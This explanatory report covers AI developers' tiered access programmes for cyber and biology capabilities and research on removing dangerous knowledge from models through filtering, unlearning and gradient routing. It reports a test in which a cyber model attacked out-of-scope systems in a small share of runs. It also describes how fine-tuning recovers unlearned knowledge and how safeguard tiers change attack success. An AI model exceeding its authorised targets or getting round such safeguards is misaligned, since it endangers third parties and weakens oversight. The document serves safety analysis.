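Anthropic also began to offer the restricted model inside finished products, which can limit what users do with it and suit organisations without the staff to build their own tools. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security and would soon be in partners' defence tools. It also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

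On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic confirmed in a note added to the Glasswing announcement that the combined programme has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the terms and gives the results of a test with Claude Opus 5.5. The model attempted each of the ten multi-stage cyber operations in CyScenarioBench five times under each set of safeguards.

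| Access | Security work it adds | Who can get it | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Code review, patching known flaws, finding flaws in one's own code, sorting alerts | Anyone | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 4 of 50 |
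| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Tests of power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and similar systems | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | 67.6% (tested with no safeguards) |

The tiers clearly separate users. Without approval, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Red Team Access they blocked nothing, and the model succeeded 68% of the time, nearly the same as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks Red Team users from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. For ordinary attacks, though, it relies almost entirely on initial vetting and later monitoring to protect against a dishonest red team.

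All ten operations were attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often Defense Access interrupts other work, such as analyzing malware. The results do show that a Defense user who needs to demonstrate a complete attack on the company's own network will usually fail. That user has to move to a higher tier, which isn't open to individuals.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI built a similar tiered system. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels: GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group doing penetration tests and similar work. It illustrates them with two requests, each answered at two neighbouring levels.

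The first request was for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, with written instructions. Standard GPT-5.5 either stopped the chat with a warning or declined and offered defensive help, such as a program that checks for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

The second request was to run that exploit against a live website and execute a harmless command there. This time, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help the user check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to attack the named site and confirmed that it worked on a test server.

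The first level of vetting therefore gives users the exploit itself, and the next level lets them use it against a real target. The site owner's permission matters most for the second request, but a website's name does not reveal whether the user has it, so OpenAI relies on its checks of the customer. It expects to widen access as it gets better at confirming who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

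OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In August came GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to be better at finding unknown flaws and turning them into attacks. The company reorganised access into two tiers at the same time. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised ones.

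OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference here because it removes only the system that screens requests and leaves in place the refusals that OpenAI trained into GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI asked for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, GPT-5.6 Sol refused both with and without Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The refusals are understandable because a thief could use such a program to take over someone's accounts, but a team hired to simulate a thief would also want it.

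Blue users lose less in other kinds of work. In OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a difficult exploit-writing test under the standard step limit. Restricting a specialised model can therefore put ordinary defenders at only a small disadvantage, as long as the general model they can use is about as strong.

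### The terms for GPT-6 Astra

That condition became harder to meet with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely, with standard safeguards that block advanced cyber work. OpenAI loosens those safeguards only for Daybreak Red customers. Blue customers can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as the general public.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. A security team approved for Blue in August is still approved, but no longer for the strongest general models. This is what one would expect if developers tighten access as models improve. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue customers reduced refusals on Astra.

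Access can also become stricter after release. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra therefore has at least three settings, and which one applies depends on what OpenAI knows about the account.

Access follows the principle of least privilege. Even for approved customers, the looser setting is off until someone turns it on for a request, and the customer's administrators can limit it to particular employees or projects.

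### GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber, released in November 2026, is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse. Approved users now get a model that is both stronger and more permissive than the one available to the public.

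GPT-6 Cyber found new flaws in Firefox and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than previously thought. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and developed 948 exploits from them, compared with 166 exploits by GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system.

The Firefox results have better outside confirmation because Mozilla classified the flaws as high severity and has released fixes for many of them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, independent verification of OpenAI's claims is limited overall.

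Reports also conflict on how much of the Linux work is finished. CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched all the flaws, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, but ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI said some fixes were still in progress.

The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by The Vanguard USA. That is about $1,270 per working exploit. A criminal group with access to the model could easily afford that.

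The Firefox results also complicate the argument for giving defenders a head start. Mozilla's engineers had already searched the browser with several generations of leading models, according to Brian Grinstead of Firefox, and GPT-6 Cyber still found serious flaws. Repairs that make one model safe to release may not be enough for the next. Defenders could therefore need early access to every new model, even if each restriction is temporary.

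OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Cyber at several points:

- The customer must be an organisation with Daybreak Red, and it needs separate approval for this model.
- The organisation's security setup has to pass a check before the model becomes available.
- Requests sent from the customer's own software must come from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen access key is useless from anywhere else.
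- Customers may use the model only for internal work on systems that they own or have permission to test. They cannot build it into something they sell.

OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers. It monitors whether users stay within their authorisation. IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd* notes that the company does not try to block every harmful request, because that would hold up legitimate security work.

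Since vetting customers does not stop a model from going beyond its instructions, OpenAI also built a test inspired by the attack on Hugging Face, with easily hacked services placed next to the real target. GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If real networks resemble the test, a customer that runs GPT-6 Cyber ten thousand times could still expect about seven such attacks.

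### Managed access in biology

OpenAI restricts its biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, to approved organisations, much as it does its cyber models. Chatbots are only part of the problem in biology, because researchers also use specialised models that learn from genetic sequences or protein structures. Some of these are small enough for a university group to build and publish. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools. Managed access falls between publishing a tool for anyone to download and keeping it private. The developer matches its checks on users to the risk the tool poses.

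Such checks achieve little if an outsider can train an equivalent tool on public data. A separate proposal would therefore sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that echoes laboratory biosafety levels. Most data would stay open, with tighter controls on data that could be used to train a model to predict which genetic changes make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity.

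Early COVID-19 research is a hard case for any such scheme. Scientists posted the virus's genome online in January 2020, and vaccine developers were working from it within days. Later that year, researchers measured how thousands of possible mutations affected how tightly the virus bound to human cells, and mapped which ones helped it escape antibodies. Other scientists used those measurements to assess new variants and antibody treatments. Someone who wanted to train a model to design a more dangerous virus would want the same measurements.

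Under rules like these, the genome would probably have faced few controls, since a sequence alone does not show which changes would make the virus worse. The mutation measurements would be much more likely to fall under a high level of control. Laboratories around the world would then have needed approval to access them during a pandemic, when even a week's delay can do serious harm. A scheme could include an emergency rule that opens the data to everyone, but that would include people who might misuse it. It could also approve laboratories in advance, which would favour established institutions over newcomers from other fields. Whether the restrictions are worthwhile depends on how often such an emergency happens and how much the restricted data would help an attacker, and there is little evidence on the second point.

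### Why cyber restrictions can end sooner

A software restriction can be temporary, because the details of a flaw are mostly harmless once a maintainer has repaired it and users have installed the repair. Researchers routinely publish the details at that point. Anthropic's use of hashes depends on this sequence. A developer can therefore hold a model back while defenders make repairs, and then release it.

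Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. A vaccine against one virus may not work against an altered version, and the design for a dangerous virus remains dangerous long after publication. Early access can still help defenders speed up vaccine research, but it doesn't remove attackers' opportunities as repairs do in software. A developer that restricts virology knowledge should expect to do so for much longer than it would restrict knowledge of software vulnerabilities.

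The contrast is less sharp for some computer systems. Power stations and waterworks often run old equipment that operators cannot switch off for an update, so a flaw could go unfixed for years. When the industrial security company Dragos tested one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant, the model was given almost no information and found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective equipment.

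The companies' rules reflect this. Anthropic keeps such systems off limits for its Red Team tier and reviews each Specialized applicant with the US government. OpenAI limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. The speed of repair may therefore be a better guide than the field to how long a restriction should last.

### What vetting costs legitimate users

Axios reported in August that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of its specialised models, to refuse far less than GPT-5.5-Cyber. But this helps only customers who qualify for Red. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

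In one test of known flaws in software such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, Astra under Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them. Blue customers who need fewer refusals can switch to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, as OpenAI suggests, but these models are less capable than Astra. Whether this leaves customers worse off than attackers depends on how good the open-weight models are.

Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days. Reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks, but qualifying organisations get Defense Access while they wait, which should be enough for most incident work. A company that applies only after a break-in may still get access too late. Hugging Face's staff, for example, immediately needed a model that would read attack commands. Vetting works much better for organisations that apply before they need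 access, and these tend to be the ones that already take security seriously.

Independent researchers face a firmer limit. Anthropic originally left them out of Glasswing, but now lets individual researchers, open-source maintainers and bounty hunters apply for Defense Access, which includes its Mythos models. Red Team Access remains closed to them. OpenAI similarly lets individuals apply for Blue but not for Red, although a few have Red as an exception.

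An individual who wants Blue must also have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Anyone who loses their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. These rules make stolen accounts much less useful to attackers, but each one will deter some honest applicants.

The companies have better answers to complaints about data retention. Security work often involves passwords, customer records and descriptions of unrepaired flaws, so some organisations insist on zero data retention, meaning the provider stores neither their requests nor the model's answers. This makes it difficult to monitor for misuse. In July, Anthropic required participants in its programme to allow data retention and told customers with zero retention to set up a separate workspace for security work.

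Help Net Security reports that, since October, organisations approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention have been able to keep that arrangement in the programme. This rule applies until Anthropic introduces a system that lets eligible companies store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

OpenAI generally requires Daybreak Red customers with zero retention to use Private Safety Processing. Encrypted records stay in the customer's storage for 30 days while automated checks look for misuse, and IT-Administrator reports that OpenAI's staff do not see the prompts or answers. This removes much of the privacy objection, though customers still have to trust the checks. An automated system may also be worse than a human at telling an unusual but legitimate job from an attack.

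Small organisations may need money and staff more than permission. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times. OpenAI also lets approved partners build Blue or Red into security products and managed services. A hospital can benefit from a restricted model this way without applying for it or employing anyone who knows how to run it. The developer also has to vet and monitor only one security firm instead of hundreds of hospitals, but a break-in at that firm could expose all its clients.

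OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, which is only a small part of the profession. Giving a few large maintainers early access is still a good way to repair shared software, since one repair to Firefox or Linux protects millions of machines. But each organisation has to find its own badly configured servers and investigate its own break-ins, so protecting the networks that run this software requires much broader access.

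Choosing which defenders get access also gives the developer considerable power over other companies, some of which compete with each other or with the developer. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually be better suited to host large projects of this kind.

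## Removing a capability from the model itself

The access programmes of 2026 mostly leave the dangerous ability in the model that the public uses, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, so anyone who gets past the public version's safeguards can use it. Removing the ability from that version's weights would prevent this.

Roland and colleagues add a practical complaint about refusals and classifiers, which is that developers have to retune them for every new model.

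Removal could also reduce mistaken refusals. A model with little knowledge of virology needs less screening on that topic, so classifiers would block fewer harmless requests. Removal also gives some protection after the weights leave the developer's servers, whether through theft or publication.

The main practical disadvantage is that the developer has to choose the dangerous subjects, and collect examples of them, before it knows what the finished model can do, because the methods that remove knowledge most reliably work during training. By contrast, a developer can adjust a classifier soon after discovering a new kind of misuse.

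### Leaving material out of the training data

Data filtering is the simplest method. A program scores every document for danger, and the developer discards those above a threshold and trains the model on the rest. Scoring is difficult because a training set can hold hundreds of millions of unlabelled documents.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some with a language model and compared six ways of classifying them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, did best but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. They instead used a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which did almost as well.

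Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse. Models trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their artificial documents differed too much from real ones. If so, a classifier's score on the artificial documents is a poor guide to how well it will filter real ones.

The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, where guessing scores 25%, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, cutting the margin over guessing by a third. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. These results are encouraging about side effects, but they are weak evidence that filtering removes dangerous knowledge, because even the models trained on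 unfiltered data barely beat guessing. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did test that in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter starts with a blocklist of terms that are common in dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to a summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass straight through. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 documents, checks the rest and removes those it flags as dangerous. This filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms.

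The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology related to weapons, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

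300 million tokens is a lot of specialised text for an attacker to collect, but it is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens each model was trained on. An attacker with more text could probably recover more of the removed capability at a small fraction of the cost of training a model.

Filters also discard a lot of harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the dangerous documents, its precision is only 44%, meaning that 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. A more selective filter would discard fewer harmless documents but miss more dangerous ones, and the model would learn from those.

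Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents may be an improvement. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this slowed a 1.8-billion-parameter model's learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in computing power, and that the effect was stronger in larger models.

Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI did this for an open-weight model, focusing on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Outsiders can rarely judge how well such filters work because companies disclose little about what they train on.

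### Why fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it avoids the cost of training a new one. One method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model further until its internal processing of dangerous text is garbled. Another, MaxEnt, pushes the model towards giving every possible next token equal probability when the text concerns the unwanted subject. Both methods are meant to preserve the model's performance on everything else.

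Neither method has to erase the knowledge to achieve this. A small change that stops the model from using the knowledge makes its predictions just as bad as erasing it would. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who call such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. Fine-tuning on a few examples of the subject removes the wrapper and makes the knowledge usable again.

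The best evidence for this explanation is that retraining restores knowledge that the examples don't contain. If the model were learning the subject afresh, a few dozen examples would teach it little more than they contain. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) used RMU to make a small model forget stories that mention trees or forests, and then retrained it on 64 such stories. The retraining reversed most of the unlearning, even on forest stories the model had never seen.

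Shilov and colleagues compared RMU with data filtering as ways to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps and 13 million tokens of biology after RMU, and 325 or 350 steps and up to 92 million tokens after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was. The original training data held roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker on the strictly filtered model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as full training uses, which is more or less teaching the subject from scratch.

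Fine-tuning attacks mainly threaten open-weight and stolen models, because people who use a hosted model usually cannot fine-tune it as they like. But testing whether fine-tuning brings back removed knowledge is useful for hosted models too, because it helps to distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge that is hidden and might be reached by a jailbreak.

### Directing knowledge to a removable part

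Gradient routing is meant to offer the durability of filtering while still letting the developer keep the knowledge for some users. For each piece of training text, the training program calculates each weight's gradient, which is how a small change to that weight would affect the prediction error, and uses it to adjust the weight. With gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these adjustments depending on the text. If training on virology papers adjusts only a small group of weights, most of the virology knowledge should end up in those weights, and the developer can delete them afterwards.

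Filtering misses any dangerous document that nobody has labelled, but gradient routing can still capture some of what the model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues showed this by confining what a model learned about the word "California" to a single dimension in its middle layers. After training, words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that dimension, although the researchers had not routed them there.

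Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Their explanation is that once some weights have learned a topic, they also help predict related unlabeled text. This leaves less error for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the topic.

Early versions of this method badly damaged the rest of the model. When the researchers deleted the virology region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters, its predictions became even worse on ordinary web text than on virology text. Its predictions were worse on virology text only after a short round of repair training.

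Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem with selective gradient masking. Text labelled as biology changes only a small dedicated part of each layer. On some of the other text, the model trains with that part switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text with no clear label updates the whole model. They tried this on the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model and then deleted the dedicated part. At any level of general ability, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. Restoring its biology ability took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same number as for the model trained with the strict filter. However, training needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

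A separate test with children's stories in English and Spanish measured how much unlabelled material leaked into the general weights. The model was trained on 144 million unlabelled tokens of Spanish. After deletion, it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

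### How GRAM works

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, handles several subjects in one model. It builds on the transformer, the standard design for language models, which is a stack of layers that each pass a list of numbers to the next. Every layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a much smaller block, an auxiliary module, for each dual-use subject. The layer adds up what the blocks produce:

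h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the blocks, and h_out is the list that comes out. E₁ is the core, which is always on. E₂ to E_N are the auxiliary modules, and each module's m is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. If the core produces 0.8 for one number in the list and the virology module produces 0.3, the layer passes on 1.1 with the module on and 0.8 with it off.

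The training text comes in batches, and the subject of a batch determines which parts of the model make the prediction and which parts learn from the error. In their main experiment with real dual-use text, Roland and colleagues used these rules:

| Batch | Parts that predict | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
| General text, 20% of the time | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
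| Virology text, half the time | Core and virology module | Core and virology module |
| Virology text, half the time | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

(The "core" in this table includes all the other shared weights, such as those that link words across a sentence.)

Turning on random modules during training on general text trains the core to work with modules on or off. In a test on children's stories without this step, general performance was good with every module deleted but fell noticeably when one was on.

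The core learns from half of the virology batches, although Anthropic's shorter account describes it as frozen during such text. In the story test, always freezing the core gave the cleanest removal but the weakest general performance. Never freezing it gave the best general performance but left much more of the knowledge in place after deletion. The researchers therefore chose a setting in between.

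To remove a subject, the developer deletes that subject's module from every layer or sets its m to 0. In the 800-million-parameter model, the researchers could also set m between 0 and 1. Performance on the subject rose smoothly as they raised m, and general performance hardly changed.

### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. A compute ratio is the share of its training that the baseline model, which trains on everything, needs to reach the same error as the model being tested. In an invented example, the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its prediction error on virology papers is 2.5 after 12,000 steps and 2.4 at the end. If a model without its virology module has an error of 2.5, its compute ratio is 12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.6.

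Even a model that has never seen a virology paper scores well above 0, because much of what helps to predict one is ordinary English and the usual style of scientific writing, which any model learns from other text. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model kept 60% of its knowledge of virology. The most informative comparison is with a model trained on filtered data, which shows how low the ratio gets when a model never saw the material.

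### Forty-eight kinds of children's story

The first experiment used two million short, computer-generated stories on 48 topics. The researchers trained a model with 26 million parameters and gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, a module each. The other 44 topics formed the core data. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the core data alone and four that each added one of the four topics. They also tested MaxEnt and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA trains a small add-on, called an adapter, without changing the finished model's own weights. For this test, they trained a model on the core data only and then an adapter for each of the four topics.

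| Compute ratio | Core topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched the filtered models closely in every column. MaxEnt removed the least, and a little fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had removed. LoRA had the lowest ratios on removed topics, but it was clearly worse on the core topics, so part of its apparent forgetting may come from the model being weaker overall.

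Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring sound outside his home, the model with its alien module wrote about a small glowing alien. With the module deleted, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The second story was still coherent, so deletion had removed the topic without impairing the model's English.

When the researchers increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20, they could still keep or remove topics in the model, although removal became slightly less complete. The total amount of text was fixed, so each module had less to learn from.

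### Four dual-use subjects

Children's stories are easy to sort by topic, so the second experiment used real text. The model had 800 million parameters, and the core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and scientific papers. The four special subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

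The researchers included general scientific papers in the core data because most of the dual-use text also came from papers. Without the general papers, a model might have predicted virology text badly just because its training data contained no citations or section headings, and the removal would have looked more effective than it was.

Deleting a GRAM module again removed the capability about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to the baseline. With its module on, virology reached a ratio of about 0.98. In a few sentences that the researchers examined word by word, turning the module off increased the errors mainly on specialist terms such as "fission" and left ordinary words almost unaffected.

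LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this main test at keeping and removing subjects and at resisting fine-tuning, and it took the same compute to train. It is also more practical, because a developer can train the core model in the usual way and add adapters later. GRAM changes the main training run, and Roland and colleagues expect that using it in production would take considerable effort. They also note that their small amounts of dual-use text favoured LoRA, which may do worse when there is much more to learn. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on larger amounts of text about these subjects.

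GRAM and LoRA each needed one training run's worth of computing power, while the five filtered models needed five times as much. The researchers kept the comparison fair by shortening GRAM's training slightly to offset its extra neurons. If GRAM's modules can be combined freely, one run yields all sixteen combinations of the four subjects, while filtering would need sixteen runs. A developer that wants only a version without any of the four subjects saves no computing power with GRAM, because filtering also takes one run.

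### Where GRAM did better than LoRA

GRAM's modules combined more reliably than LoRA's adapters. With all four modules on, the GRAM model did as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. LoRA's performance fell on every subject when all four adapters were on. This difference matters for a customer such as a national laboratory that might need both virology and nuclear physics, but the two methods are about equal for a customer who needs only one subject.

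GRAM also worked much better than filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half of the training text for a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, so the core model learned from a great deal of virology. GRAM trained all its parts on the unlabelled text, with every module on. After the researchers removed the four subjects, the compute ratios on them (lower is better) were 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's general performance was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

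Absorption would explain this result. The virology module already helps to predict an unlabelled virology paper, so it may store most of what the model learns from that paper. Roland and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly. They also had to change the sizes of the core and modules to get good results when labels were missing.

This is GRAM's most important advantage, because no developer will ever have perfect labels for a full training set. But the researchers removed labels without regard to the text's content, and a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. For instance, it may catch every textbook chapter but miss a dangerous method described in unusual terms. If the missed documents are unlike the ones that trained the module, the module may absorb much less from them. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

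### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The third experiment repeated the test at seven model sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, then 2 and 5 billion. The core training text grew with the models, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and the amount of dual-use text stayed at 1% of the core text. At each size, the researchers kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

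GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every model size. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as models got larger. Roland and colleagues think this is because small models spend most of their training on basic language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn the specialist material and so lose more when it is missing.

This result favors removal, but the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. The larger models still had lower prediction error on the removed subjects than the smaller ones. If an attacker needs a fixed level of knowledge to do harm, a large enough model might provide it even with the module deleted and performance far below its baseline.

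The evidence is weakest for the largest models. The researchers trained three copies of each model up to 800 million parameters but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion, so they can't tell how much of the results at those two sizes is due to chance. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. They trace this to a change in how they combined the updates from small groups of text. At the smaller sizes, the old procedure had weakened the modules' learning, so they showed the model more dual-use text to compensate. At 5 billion, they fixed the procedure but kept the extra text.

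In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, the change raised GRAM's ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on subjects it was meant to keep, but barely moved the ratio on removed subjects. The anomaly is therefore only weak evidence against GRAM's ability to remove knowledge. It does mean that the results for kept subjects at 5 billion parameters are not comparable with the rest, and that small details of the training code can matter more than the choice between GRAM and LoRA.

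### How much the attacks could prove

Roland and colleagues tested whether removed knowledge would come back by fine-tuning each of the larger models on about 0.5 million tokens per removed subject. GRAM, LoRA and filtering held up well, but this is a small attack. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million tokens, 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues say that a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

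The size of the attack also affects the claim that larger models resist better. It stayed at 0.5 million tokens while the models and their training data grew. That was equal to more than a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2% in the largest model's. Anthropic concludes that getting around the protection became relatively harder and more expensive with scale. The test shows that a fixed amount of text helps an attacker less on a larger model, but to find out how fast the cost of a successful attack rises, researchers would have to keep adding text until the knowledge came back.

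The compute ratio measures only prediction. The researchers did not test any of the GRAM models on practical tasks, and most were probably too small to do them. Prediction error usually tracks ability on real tasks, but a dangerous task may depend on a few facts that hardly affect the average error. Tests like these also cannot show whether some abilities are too entangled with general knowledge to remove, or how much of a removed ability a user could restore by supplying the missing material in a prompt.

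Roland and colleagues also stopped at the first stage of training. Before release, developers train a model further to follow instructions, and often to carry out long tasks by trial and error. The researchers do not know whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. For example, if the core had to answer questions on a missing module's subject, it might learn to work around the gap. Anthropic is not sure it will ever use GRAM in a production model.

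## The case for wide release, and how long a restriction lasts

A developer that removes virology knowledge from its model, or limits exploit-writing to vetted customers, controls only its own model. Other companies are also training models, and several publish the weights. Critics of restriction argue that a limit on one model stops working once someone else releases a model with the same ability. Until then, a few firms have the ability and decide who else can use it. The critics would rather the effort went into defences that work whatever models exist.

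Many people who argue for wide release take the danger seriously. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that advanced models could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only answer is to keep such models from most people indefinitely. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed something close to that. They wanted governments and companies to track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into models, so that terrorists never get access to dangerous abilities.

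### Why limits on a fixed ability wear off

Toner's argument depends on whether a policy tries to control the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time, or a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack the power grid. Frontier models cost more to train every year, so only a few organisations can build them. The first model to reach a fixed level may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Preventing misuse means controlling a fixed level, because a novice needs only enough help to succeed, and an older or cheaper model may provide it.

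She compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Costs have been falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. That finding is about general performance, and the skills needed for a long attack may not fit into a small model as easily.

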